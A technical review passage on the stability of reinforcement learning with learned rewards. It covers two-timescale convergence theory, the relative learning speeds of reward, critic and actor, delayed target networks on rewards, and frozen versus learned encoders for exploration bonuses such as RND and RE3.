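Slowing the policy delays the divergence but makes it faster relative to how much the policy has learned, because the feature has more time to respond fully to each change in the policy. Weakening the feature's response can prevent divergence. If the feature settles at cy instead of 2y, the policy's equation becomes y′ = ε(c − 1)y, which is stable when c is below 1. Freezing the feature also prevents it, since the policy then settles at the fixed value of x.

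For linear systems with any number of variables, Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, gives a test. Write the equations as

x′ = −A₁₁x − A₁₂y

y′ = ε(−A₂₁x − A₂₂y)

and compute Δ = A₂₂ − A₂₁A₁₁⁻¹A₁₂. The system meets the conditions if all eigenvalues of A₁₁ and of Δ have positive real parts. The condition on A₁₁ means that the reward settles when the policy is fixed, and the condition on Δ means that the policy settles when the reward keeps up with it. Both loops have A₁₁ = 1. The restraining loop has Δ = −2 + 3 = 1 and passes, while the reinforcing loop has Δ = 1 − 2 = −1 and fails.

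### Which part should learn fastest?

The restraining loop converges only if the feature learns faster than the policy. If the policy were faster, it would follow y′ = 2y − 3x with the feature x treated as fixed, and y would move away from its equilibrium. Convergence requires the fast part to settle on its own while the slow part is held fixed. This condition is not sufficient, because each part of the reinforcing loop would settle on its own, but the loop is unstable whichever part is faster.

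A full system usually has three learners: the reward, the critic and the policy, which this literature calls the actor. One natural order makes the reward features fastest, the critic slower and the actor slowest. The actor needs values that belong to its current behaviour, and the critic can learn those only from a reward that has settled. (Learning speeds can matter inside the encoder as well, where a fast predictor may prevent representation collapse.)

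This order is consistent with the earlier advice to give the reward a lower learning rate than the critic, because both aim for a small drift per update. Once a fast encoder has caught up with a slow policy, it changes only as the policy changes, and because λ is Lipschitz, the drift is at most a constant times the policy's step. However, a larger encoder step size passes more random variation to the reward and from there to the critic. A slow reward is less noisy, but it may reflect data from a policy that has since changed. A delayed copy of the reward network also slows the reward, without slowing the network being trained.

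*A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2026) analyses an arrangement close to the reward-first order. The agent maximises the average reward per step. It keeps a running estimate of that average and subtracts it from each reward before the critic learns from the result. The learning speeds of the estimate and the critic stay in a fixed ratio, and the actor learns more slowly. Because the estimate changes with the policy, the critic's reward signal does too. But the estimate is a single number and the underlying reward is fixed, so the problem is much simpler than one with an encoder that changes during training.

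#### A slow critic and a fast actor

*Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) reverses the usual learning speeds of the actor and critic. Normally the critic learns faster, so it estimates the values of a nearly constant policy, which the actor then improves. This imitates policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between evaluating a policy in full and improving it. When the actor learns faster, it finds the best action for nearly constant value estimates, and the critic then moves toward the resulting targets. This imitates value iteration, with the actor replacing the explicit search for the best action in each update, which can be hard when there are many actions.

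Bhatnagar and colleagues prove convergence when values are stored in a table, and compare the two orders in grid worlds over 100 million steps. On a grid with 1,000 states, one set of step sizes gave a final value error of 17.6 for the reversed order and 79.3 for the standard order. Another set gave errors of 41.5 and 41.3, so the choice of step sizes mattered at least as much as the order. The average rewards were nearly the same in each comparison. With neural networks on a grid with 10,000 states, both errors were around 8,000. The researchers consider their tests with function approximation less conclusive because such systems may have several equilibria.

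*Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2024) extends the reversed order to a critic that is linear in fixed features. Its algorithm needs about e^−(2+δ) samples to bring the critic's mean squared error below a target e, where δ > 0 can be arbitrarily small. Earlier work on the standard order needed about e^−2.5. For e = 0.01, that is a little over 10,000 samples compared with 100,000, before constants and logarithms. The comparison is rough because the figure for the standard order counts samples until the policy is nearly stationary. Single-speed versions reach e^−2 but lack proofs that the weights stay bounded and converge with probability one.

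With a co-trained reward, the slower critic in the reversed order falls further behind as the reward drifts, so the reward would have to change even more slowly. These analyses do not include this effect.

#### A fast policy and a slow reward

Inverse reinforcement learning offers the clearest case for making the reward slow. Its aim is to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, look for the reward whose optimal policy makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. Older methods solved the whole reinforcement learning problem again after each change to the reward. Zeng and colleagues instead repeat a short cycle:

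1. Compute the values of the current policy under the current reward.
2. Improve the policy by one step, making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value.
3. Sample one episode from the expert and one from the new policy.
4. Change the reward weights so that the expert's episode scores higher relative to the policy's.

The comparison in the last step is meaningful only if the policy is close to the best one for the current reward. Otherwise the reward learns to penalise mistakes that come from too little training. The policy is fast because its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step when the reward is fixed. If E_k is the largest error in the values that determine the policy, it obeys

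E_k ≤ γE_{k−1} + 2L‖step_k‖

where step_k is the latest change in the reward weights and L measures how strongly the optimal values respond to such a change. This is the tracking recursion from the previous section, with the policy now trailing the reward.

The guarantee requires the reward's step size to be set in advance to a constant divided by √K, where K is the planned number of cycles. The average policy error and the average squared gradient of the likelihood then both fall in proportion to 1/√K. The reward must change smoothly with its weights, and the starting state's influence on the environment must decay at a geometric rate. The objective includes a bonus for randomness in the policy, which makes the best policy for each reward unique. For a neural-network reward, the theorem guarantees convergence only to a point where the gradient is zero. If the reward is linear in fixed features,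 any such point is a global optimum.

In experiments with one expert episode per task, Zeng and colleagues tested a reward that depends only on the state and one that also depends on the action. Across both versions and five simulated robots, the method scored between 79% and 101% of the expert's return. They also used a reward learned on one four-legged robot to train another with different dynamics. The new policy scored 188, compared with 156 for the best rival method and 320 for training on the true reward. These experiments replaced the exact policy step with a few updates of soft actor-critic, which the theorem does not cover, but they suggest that the learned reward describes more than how to beat one particular policy.

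Adversarial methods also train a reward against a policy. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that the min-max form of inverse reinforcement learning, with a bonus for randomness, is equivalent to maximum likelihood when expert data are unlimited. For this family at least, any difference in stability between the two would have to come from the training procedure or from limited data.

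In all these orders, the fast part computes something that the slow part's update treats as given. An encoder that describes the policy's data should therefore be fast, while a reward that learns from the failures of a well-trained policy should be slow. Bhatnagar and colleagues compare the two speeds to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The slow learner is the leader, the player who can take the other's response into account. Making the policy slow and the reward fast puts the policy in this position, which is awkward if the reward is supposed to provide a fixed standard for the policy.

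### How quickly the errors shrink

Borkar's theorem does not give the number of updates needed for convergence. *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2020) explains that this number is hard to determine partly because the problem is circular. The rate at which the fast variable approaches λ(y) depends on how quickly y converges, which in turn depends on how close the fast variable is to λ(y), so a proof has to control both at once.

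Dalal, Szörényi and colleagues (2017), in *Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Timescale Stochastic Approximation with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, obtained the first concentration bound, a bound that holds with a stated high probability, for linear updates. They follow the difference z = x − λ(y) instead of x itself. The target of x moves with the policy, but the target of z is always zero. If the fast step size is k^−p and the slow one is k^−q, the error after n updates is at most a constant times the larger of

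n^−p/2 (with a logarithmic factor) and n^−(q−p)

The n^−p/2 term comes from noise and the other from the limited separation of speeds. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, both exponents are −0.3, so neither source dominates. Reducing the error tenfold then takes roughly 2,000 times as many updates. The analysis doesn't require the squares of the step sizes to have a finite sum, but it assumes that the algorithm pulls the weights back into a bounded region at updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and that the solution lies well inside that region.

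For nonlinear updates, Chandak proves that the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/k when both step sizes are of order 1/k. The ratio of the step sizes only has to stay below a threshold, not tend to zero, much as ε had to stay below 0.5 in the restraining loop. This threshold depends on constants that developers seldom know. The proof assumes two contraction conditions in place of unique resting points. For a fixed policy, the fast update must bring any two values of x closer together by a constant factor, and the slow update must do the same for any two policies once x has settled.

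Letting the ratio of the slow step size to the fast one tend to zero removes the threshold but slows convergence somewhat. With a fast step of k^−a, where a lies between 0.5 and 1, and a slow step of order 1/k, the bound is of order k^−a. The previous best bound was of order k^−2/3. Chandak asked whether the slow variable could converge at a rate of 1/k in this setting without further assumptions.

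Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, answer this for a simplified model of the updates near the solution. The slow variable's mean squared error has the order

k^−1 + k^−a(1+ρ)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the slow update depends on errors in the fast variable. An example shows that the rate cannot be improved for all such systems unless the update itself changes.

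The slower term arises because noise does not always average out. Suppose a feature is off by +0.1 half the time and by −0.1 the other half. A reward that is linear in the feature is then correct on average, but one that depends on the absolute error is off by 0.1 every time, and one that depends on the squared error is off by 0.01. The absolute value has ρ = 0, which gives the rate k^−a, while the square has ρ = 1, which gives the full rate of 1/k. A reward such as −‖φ(s) − φ(goal)‖ behaves like the absolute value near the goal, so encoder noise could bias it most where precision matters.

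Sarkar and Aggarwal remove the bias with a third variable that learns at an intermediate speed. This variable tracks the average of the nonlinear term, and the slow update subtracts that average. In their model, this restores the 1/k rate for every ρ. In a general system, λ(y) is unknown, so the term can't be observed directly and the correction needs additional information.

These mean-square results describe an average over many runs. *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026) proves bounds that hold with high probability within a single run, and it lets the policy control the data. The tracking bound requires only the fast update to be a contraction. The algorithm moves the slow weights back into a bounded region whenever an update takes them outside it. Convergence also requires some measure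 of the slow weights' error to shrink over every fixed stretch of time.

If that measure shrinks by a constant factor, the errors of both variables fall at a rate close to n^−1/3. An actor-critic algorithm with a particular pair of step sizes converges faster. Its shortfall from the best policy in the allowed class shrinks like (log n)/n, and its critic's error like (log n)/√n. The environment must have finitely many states, including one that the process returns to within a bounded average time under every policy. This condition can be hard to meet in exploration problems, which are often difficult because most policies almost never reach certain states.

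Panda and Bhatnagar's 2026 bound on the actor's error also holds at every update after a chosen point n₀. One of its terms shrinks only as n₀^−1/4, so halving that term requires a starting point 16 times later. The bound requires that the critic be linear, that the weights of both actor and critic stay in bounded regions, and that performance be strongly concave in the actor's weights, which means it has a single peak and is curved everywhere. In three small test environments, the distance to the estimated best weights fell steadily. However, that estimate came from long runs of the same algorithm, so the result is stronger evidence that the runs agree with one another than that they found the optimum.

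### Constant step sizes, adaptive optimisers and many equilibria

Deep reinforcement learning often uses constant learning rates, whose squares have an infinite sum. The weights then keep fluctuating instead of converging. For example, if each update moves x a fraction a of the way to zero and adds a times noise of variance 1, the variance of x settles at a/(2 − a). With a = 0.01, the standard deviation of x stays at about 0.07 however long training lasts. A reward computed from such features therefore keeps changing slightly even after the policy has stopped changing.

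Constant learning rates also fix the ratio of the two speeds. The restraining loop works indefinitely at a ratio of 0.1 but never at 1, and the threshold in a real system is unknown. Zeng and colleagues' guarantee allows a constant reward step within a run if longer runs use smaller steps. Chandak mentions a similar earlier result, in which the constant steps are chosen for a planned number of updates and the bound applies only at the end.

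The theorems above assume step sizes fixed in advance, but adaptive optimisers adjust them during training. Adam, a widely used one, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's recent size. Suppose the encoder's gradients are around 1 and the policy's around 0.01. With equal learning rates, plain gradient steps would move the policy 100 times more slowly than the encoder, whereas Adam would move both at about the same speed. The ratio of their speeds can also change during training as gradients grow, shrink or become noisier, so the two nominal learning rates do not determine which part is slow. To find out, a developer would have to measure how much the rewards and the policy's action probabilities change per update.

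The assumption of unique resting points fits deep networks least. The same data can lead an encoder to many different sets of weights, for example because rotating all features may leave the encoder's own loss unchanged. There is then no single λ(y), and the policy's equation has several possible right-hand sides. Borkar's generalisation covers this case with a differential inclusion, an equation that permits a set of directions at each point. The result is that the policy approaches a set of paths consistent with these directions. It doesn't determine which path the policy will take, and the set may contain cycles.

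The encoder can safely have many resting weights for a given policy if they all produce the same reward. For instance, if the head rotates along with the features, the average policy update is the same at each of the encoder's resting points. The set of permitted directions then shrinks to one, and the policy again follows an ordinary differential equation. So only the reward function would need to be unique for each policy. A fixed head on a rotating encoder does not meet this condition. Even with a unique reward, the policy may have several resting points.

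*Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives a weaker version of the theorem that requires only a resting point that attracts nearby weights. But the fast weights must eventually stay within a bounded region from which they would reach the right resting point whatever the slow weights are. A large change in the policy's data could push an encoder out of such a region, and it might then settle on weights that give a different reward for the same behaviour.

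The Lipschitz condition is also doubtful for networks whose weights are unbounded. If a network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, the gradient of its squared error with respect to u contains a term proportional to uv², which grows faster than linearly in the weights. Keeping the weights in a bounded region restores the condition, but the convergence analysis must then cover solutions on the region's boundary.

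The theory is still useful for finding out which kind of loop a system has. A developer could train the encoder to convergence on data from one fixed policy, repeat this for a slightly different policy, and score the same episodes with both resulting rewards. If a small increase in some behaviour leads to a reward that favours it more, the system may resemble the reinforcing loop. The developer would then have to weaken the encoder's response or freeze the encoder, because lowering the policy's learning rate would not fix the problem.

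## Does a target network help when it is placed on the reward?

Deep reinforcement learning commonly uses a target network, a delayed copy of a network that keeps training targets steadier by computing them while the original continues to learn. Developers usually place it on the critic, but a delayed copy can also compute the reward. This shields the policy from sudden changes in the reward, including changes that would have corrected the policy.

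### Target networks in value learning

Parr (2022), in *Paused Agent Replay Refresh*, describes the problem that the copy addresses in DQN. An update that raises the estimate Q(s, a) tends to raise Q(s′, a′) too, because the same weights compute both. If Q also supplies the target, the target rises along with the estimate, and the policy may diverge or oscillate. DQN therefore computes the target as

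y = r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′)

where Q̄ is a copy that takes over the weights of Q every 10,000 training steps. Between copies, Q learns toward fixed estimates. Many actor-critic algorithms use an EMA copy instead, which moves a little after every update:

w̄ ← τw̄ + (1 − τ)w

Here w is the current weights, w̄ is the copy's weights, and τ is slightly below 1. Both kinds of copy stabilize only the value estimate in the target, so the reward r can still change at every update if it comes from a network that is being trained.

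Whether a target network stabilises learning depends on how the targets change with the weights. Suppose all rewards are zero, so the correct values are zero too, and γ = 0.9. If a critic estimates w for one state and 2w for the next, the target for the first state is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, so any positive w grows. If the target network is updated only after w reaches its target, w still grows, but in jumps, from 1 to 1.8 to 3.24.

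The delay introduced by a target network can also make learning diverge. If the estimate for the next state is −(5/3)w, the target is −1.5w. Without a copy, small updates starting from w = 1 bring w to zero, because the target moves toward zero as w shrinks. With a copy that is updated only after w reaches the target, w goes from 1 to −1.5, then to 2.25 and −3.375.

A copy can help when some weights learn much faster than others. Take a critic with two weights, whose targets are 1.5(w₁ + w₂) and −1.5(w₁ + w₂). Each update moves w₁ by 1% of the distance to its target and w₂ by 0.1%. Without a copy, w₁ grows before w₂ can offset it, and the estimates oscillate more and more widely. Refreshing the copy only after both weights have reached their targets takes the pair from (1, 0) to (1.5, −1.5), whose sum is zero, and then to (0, 0). In this example, the weights converge if the copy is refreshed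 every 1,000 updates but not if it is refreshed every 100.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, attribute the benefit to this kind of imbalance. They treat all the updates between two copies as a single update of the target network and ask whether it shrinks the error. With constant step sizes, suitable regularisation and a well-chosen copying interval, they prove convergence even for a nonlinear critic that learns from another policy's data, a setting in which ordinary bootstrapping can diverge. With step sizes that decay to zero, the interval doesn't affect whether learning eventually converges, because a fixed number of ever smaller updates changes the network less and less, until a whole interval has the effect of one small ordinary update.

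*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives a condition under which Q-learning with a critic that is linear in fixed features converges to the exact solution for every sufficiently long copying interval and every sufficiently slow EMA copy. When the critic fits each set of targets completely, errors must shrink under every possible sequence of action selections, because the maximum in the target can select different actions as the weights change. Convergence without a copy does not guarantee convergence with one. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) makes the same point about evaluating a fixed policy, and the example with the target −1.5w illustrates it.

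The proofs make different assumptions about how the copy is updated. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 result by a separate group led by Zhang, in which the copy learns on a slower timescale than a linear critic and the system converges to a regularised solution instead of the original one. According to *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026), several existing guarantees each depend on a particular form of update and do not carry over to one another or to training steps that do not follow a gradient. The proofs by Lee and by Fellows and colleagues also assume a fixed reward, so they do not cover a copy that computes the reward.

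### How old is the reward?

A delayed reward copy has to include both the encoder and the head. An old head that reads new features can reverse the ranking of states, as the rotation example showed. With a delayed reward r̄ and a delayed critic, the target becomes

y = r̄(s, a) + γ max Q̄(s′, a′)

A target copy of the critic delays an estimate of how well the agent will do, but a target copy of the reward delays the objective itself. Once training has settled, each copy matches its original, so the delay can affect whether training converges but not the points it can converge to.

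In an EMA copy, the current weights count for 1 − τ, the previous ones for (1 − τ)τ, and so on. The mean age of the weights in the copy, measured in updates, is therefore

τ/(1 − τ)

which is 99 at τ = 0.99, 199 at τ = 0.995 and 999 at τ = 0.999. A periodic copy renewed every m updates has a mean age of (m − 1)/2, so renewal every 199 updates matches τ = 0.99. Early in training, an EMA copy consists mostly of the starting weights. At τ = 0.999 they still make up 82% of it after 200 updates and 37% after 1,000.

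An EMA copy is good at removing noise. If the reward varies independently from one update to the next, the copy reduces the standard deviation of that variation to about 7% at τ = 0.99 and 2% at τ = 0.999. It also spreads out a sudden jump, passing on half of it after 69 or 693 updates. (These figures apply directly if the reward is linear in the weights. For a neural network, averaging the weights is not the same as averaging the rewards. A reward of uvx is the same for u = v = 1 and for u = v = −1, but the average of the two sets of weights gives zero.)

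A target network on the reward does not reduce steady drift. If all rewards rise by 0.01 per update, an EMA copy soon rises at the same rate, but with a delay. With γ = 0.99, the critic's worst-case lag behind the copied reward's values is still 100, as in the tracking bound. When τ = 0.99, those values are another 99 behind the values for the newest reward. A periodic copy renewed every 100 updates does no better on average. The critic's error jumps to 158 at each renewal and falls to 58 before the next, with a mean of 100. Only a slower or frozen reward network would reduce the drift.

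### A delayed copy in the two loops

The restraining and reinforcing loops from the theory of separate learning speeds show what delay does when the policy also influences the reward. Let the policy y, which still learns at speed ε, now read a delayed copy z of the reward feature x. The copy follows the feature at speed κ:

z′ = κ(x − z)

If each update moves the feature 1% of the way to its resting point, κ = 1 corresponds to τ = 0.99 and κ = 0.1 to τ = 0.999.

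With the copy, the restraining loop becomes

x′ = −x + y

y′ = ε(2y − 3z)

and its solutions grow or shrink at rates s that satisfy

(s + 1)(s − 2ε)(s + κ) + 3εκ = 0

All of them shrink if 1 + κ − 2ε is positive and

(1 + κ − 2ε)(κ − 2ε(1 + κ)) > εκ

At ε = 0.1, κ must be above 0.283. The loop is stable without a copy or with a fast one, but a slow copy makes it unstable.

The reinforcing loop becomes

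x′ = −x + 2y

y′ = ε(−y + z)

and the constant term of its equation for s is −εκ. This is negative for every positive κ, so one solution always grows. The table shows both loops at ε = 0.1.

| Copy | Mean age in updates | Restraining loop | Reinforcing loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Returns to zero | Doubles every 820 updates |
| τ = 0.99 | 99 | Returns to zero | Doubles every 940 updates |
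| τ = 0.999 | 999 | Each cycle is about 190 times larger than the last | Doubles every 1,790 updates |

The restraining loop fails because the correction comes too late. Without correction, the policy's tendency grows by a factor of 2.7 every 500 updates, while the reward that should restrain it is on average 999 updates old. Slowing the policy fixes this. At ε = 0.01, the threshold for κ falls to 0.021, so a copy with τ = 0.999 is fast enough. A developer who delays the reward must therefore make the policy slow relative to both the copy and the feature.

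In the reinforcing loop, a target network that updates slowly enough could delay divergence until after the training run ends. That may be all a developer needs, but the benefit comes from keeping the reward almost frozen. With a longer run or faster updates, the reward would diverge during training again.

No linear loop of this form becomes stable through delay. Write it as x′ = −x + by and y′ = ε(cy + dz). Without the copy, it diverges if εc > 1 or if c + bd > 0. Adding the copy gives the equation

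s³ + (1 + κ − εc)s² + (κ(1 − εc) − εc)s − εκ(c + bd) = 0

The loop is stable only if every coefficient is positive. The coefficient of s is negative if εc > 1, and the constant term is negative if c + bd > 0, so the loop still diverges in either case.

Real systems have many features, noisy gradients and finite steps, so delay can still help them in ways this calculation omits. The critic with two weights is one example. But delay is harmful wherever quick changes in the reward restrain the policy. A delayed curiosity bonus, for example, keeps rewarding the agent for returning to a familiar room. Similarly, if a policy has found a flaw in a learned reward and new training data then remove it, a copy with τ = 0.999 still gives half of the undeserved reward 693 updates later.

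### Evidence from learned rewards

Qian, Weng and Tan (2023), in *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a target network directly on the reward. Their method, LR4GPM, is for tasks that come with a score for overall performance but no reward for single steps. In a simulated driving task, for example, 40% of the score depends on finishing safely and quickly, 10% on staying near the centre of the lane and 50% on the distance covered. The system repeats two phases:

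1. It trains a reward network so that the sum of the rewards, passed through a second learned function, predicts the scores of recorded runs.
2. It trains the policy on these rewards with PPO and records new runs.

The system keeps an older copy of the reward network and refreshes it at regular intervals to avoid sudden, large changes in the reward. In the published algorithm, the policy's reward is a weighted sum of the current network's output and the copy's. With equal weights, a jump of 1 in the current network's output raises the policy's reward by 0.5 at first and by another 0.5 at the next refresh. Qian and colleagues also give the reward network the highest learning rate, which lets it adapt quickly, and the actor the lowest. In the driving task, the rates are 0.0051 for the reward network, 0.0003 for the critic and 0.0001 for the actor.

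In the driving task, Qian and colleagues found that removing the copy lowered the score and increased its variance, though they show only learning curves and give no final figures. Their ablation comes closest to testing the effect of delay on a reward, but it also removes averaging. Averaging the outputs of two reward networks with independent errors of equal size reduces the standard deviation of the error by 29%, even if neither network is old. To separate the two effects, one could train the policy on the older copy alone, or on the average of two current networks with different starting weights.

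Parr's method similarly keeps an exploration bonus fixed between periodic updates. The bonus is a network's error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Every 10,000 training steps, the method pauses learning, retrains the predictor from scratch, and recomputes the bonus and value target for every transition in the replay buffer. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are rare, agents first scored 2,500 points in all ten evaluation episodes after an average of 30.9 million frames. An earlier on-policy agent with the same kind of bonus needed about 217 million frames to reach 2,500. This result shows that an exploration bonus can work well without changing at every step, but not how much the delay contributed, because the systems differ in many other ways, including the use of a replay buffer.

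Parr also tested delay more directly, though on the value estimates rather than the reward. For transitions collected since the last pause, either the current critic or a copy from that pause was used to compute the targets and set how often each transition was replayed. Runs took an average of 30.9 million frames with the current critic and 47.8 million with the copy. This difference is surprisingly large, since the change affects at most 3.8% of the buffer at any time. However, there were only three runs with the current critic and four with the copy, and the slowest run with the current critic took longer than the fastest with the copy.

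### Evidence from delayed baselines

Delayed copies also supply the prediction targets in the curiosity method BYOL-Explore and the majority-vote answers in some language-model training. In language models, they also serve as a baseline, the level from which the system measures the reward.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, train a language model to write a short thought before it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in ordinary text. The reward for a thought c is

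r(c) = log p_θ(x | context, c) − log p̄(x | context)

where x is the token that actually comes next, p_θ is the current model's probability for it and p̄ is the probability from an EMA copy with τ = 0.999, which predicts without a thought. If the thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the reward is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues reject a frozen baseline because the model would move too far away from it and could then earn a reward for a useless thought simply by having become better at predicting text. They also reject a baseline with no delay because the log ratio would shrink toward zero and invite degenerate strategies. The EMA copy is meant to be recent enough for a fair comparison but old enough to discourage reward hacking.

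In the published algorithm, however, the baseline has no effect on what the model learns. The system samples 16 thoughts for each context in its main setting and subtracts their mean reward from each reward. All 16 have the same baseline, so it cancels. Suppose there are just two thoughts, with log-probabilities of −1.0 and −1.4:

| Baseline | Rewards | Differences from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
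| −1.1 | 0.1 and −0.3 | 0.2 and −0.2 |

The model learns only from the differences, which the algorithm multiplies by a constant. A stop-gradient also prevents gradients from passing through the reward. A frozen, delayed or current baseline would therefore produce the same policy update, and τ would affect only the reported reward. The term that influences training, log p_θ(x | context, c), comes from the current model without delay.

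The reported gains therefore cannot come from the delay. The average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9%. The ablations varied the number of thoughts, their length and the strength of a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, but not τ. They lasted 200 steps, after which the baseline still consisted mostly of the starting weights. Even if the baseline did not cancel, there would have been little chance of seeing a difference between a delayed baseline and a frozen one in so short a run.

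Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoopRPT*, did compare a moving copy with a fixed one. They train a looped language model, which passes its hidden state through the same layers up to four times before predicting a token and can stop early. An EMA copy with τ = 0.995, called the teacher, predicts the same token. The reward for stopping after pass k is

R(k) = [ℓ(k) − b] − λ(k − t)

where ℓ(k) is the log-probability that the current model gives to the correct token after pass k, and b is the teacher's log-probability for it at the teacher's own stopping point t. The penalty λ lies between 0.02 and 0.03 per pass and is higher for tokens about which the teacher is more certain.

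The moving teacher worked best. A teacher fixed at the starting weights did worse, and training without a teacher led to very early stopping and a collapse in accuracy. Tang and colleagues show these results in a chart but don't give the numbers in the text. They argue that a fixed teacher limits what the model can learn, while a moving one raises the standard as the model improves, and that without a teacher the model exploits early stopping.

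The reward formula does not support the last part of this explanation. For a given token, b and λt are the same at every stopping point, so they cancel when the system compares rewards across passes or sampled stopping points. Removing only the baseline would therefore not have changed training. But the version without a teacher also lacked a penalty that keeps the model close to the teacher, and the lack of that penalty may have caused the collapse. A separate ablation removed both the penalty and the loss that trains the stopping policy. Accuracy on hard tokens fell only from 34.8% to 34.2%, but the penalty may matter most while the stopping policy is learning.

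The difference between the moving and the fixed teacher must likewise come from something other than b. The teacher also selects the uncertain tokens on which the model trains, sets λ and anchors the penalty, and fixing the teacher changes all three. The comparison shows that a moving teacher suits this system better than a fixed one, but it does not show how much delay is best, because it did not include a teacher without delay. The full method did raise the 2.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on hard tokens from 34.4% to 37.2%, while reducing the average number of passes from 3.51 to 2.28. Ordinary training on the same data reached 35.2% accuracy.

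None of these ablations isolates the effect of delaying a reward. A test of that effect should use a target network whose output changes the relative rewards of the actions being compared, and should vary only τ, from 0 (no delay) to 1 (frozen). Some delay should help if most changes in the reward are noise. But if the reward must change quickly to restrain the policy, performance should collapse above some value of τ, and that value should be higher when the policy learns more slowly.

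## Should the features behind an exploration reward be frozen or learned?

A frozen encoder is the limiting case of a delayed copy, with τ = 1. Researchers have compared frozen and learned features most directly for exploration bonuses, with conflicting results. In some experiments, an encoder with fixed random weights worked as well as or better than a trained one, while in others, freezing the features left the agent barely able to learn.

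### Three ways to reward novelty

The curiosity bonus described earlier is the error of a forward model, ‖f(s, a) − φ(s′)‖². The best-known version, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), uses inverse-dynamics features for φ.

Random network distillation (RND) drops the forward prediction. In this method, which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, an encoder φ keeps its random starting weights, and a second network p learns to reproduce its output for the same observation. The reward is

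r = ‖p(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Neural networks tend to make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, so the reward is high in unfamiliar states. Burda and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits. They trained p mostly on zeros, plus a varying number of images of one other digit. As that number grew, p's error on new images of the digit fell. In principle, p could learn to copy φ perfectly on every input, which would remove the reward, but p did not generalise that far with ordinary training.

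RE3, a method from Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration*, needs no predictor at all. It rewards a state for lying far from the other states in the replay buffer:

r(s) = log(‖φ(s) − φ_k(s)‖ + 1)

where φ_k(s) is the k-th closest feature vector in the buffer, with k = 3 in the main experiments. Apart from constants, the average log distance to the k-th neighbour estimates the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads over the feature space. Suppose k = 1 and the closest stored vector is at a distance of 6. The reward is log 7, or about 1.95. If the agent then stores a state at a distance of 0.5, the reward drops to log 1.5, or about 0.41.

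With a frozen encoder, the RE3 reward for a given state cannot rise as the buffer fills, because a new point never increases the distance to the k-th neighbour. A learned encoder removes this guarantee. It would also force RE3, which saves each state's features when the agent reaches it, to either encode the whole buffer again after an update or compare new features with outdated ones.

### Evidence for freezing

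Burda and colleagues trained agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only for evaluation. They also hid the ends of episodes from the agents, because these can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent that only tries to stay alive scores well.

| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Result with curiosity alone |
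|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor in every environment |
| Random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Beat random play in 70% of Atari games |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe | Beat random play in 75% of Atari games |
| Variational autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes | No better than the two above, and somewhat unstable |

Stable features alone are not enough. Pixels never change and leave nothing out, yet they performed worst. Burda and colleagues suggest that small irrelevant details dominate the error when the forward model has to predict whole images.

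In a direct comparison, learned inverse-dynamics features beat frozen random features in 55% of the Atari games, or about 26 of 48. If each game were a coin toss, the learned features would win at least 26 about a third of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that freezing the features does little harm on Atari than that learning them helps. Burda and colleagues attribute the strength of random features partly to the fixed target, which is easier for the forward model to learn.

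Learned features had a clearer advantage when the agent moved to a new setting. Burda and colleagues trained agents by curiosity alone on the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* and then on another level. Prior training helped with both random and inverse-dynamics features when both levels had daytime colours, but only with inverse-dynamics features when the new level took place at night. A random network responds to a change of colour as it does to any other change in the image, whereas inverse-dynamics training does little to make a network encode colours that do not help identify the action. The night result comes from a single pair of levels, and the researchers call for more tests.

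One could also train an encoder first and then freeze it. But Burda and colleagues point out that before the agent has learned to explore, it can collect training images only by acting at random, so most of the images would come from around its starting point.

Seo and colleagues compared frozen and continually trained encoders for the nearest-neighbour bonus, using simulated robots that learn from camera images. The robots learned faster with a frozen random encoder than with one trained on inverse dynamics or by contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. In one running task with sparse rewards, an agent with the RE3 bonus reached an average return of about 602, while the same algorithm without the bonus failed to solve the task.

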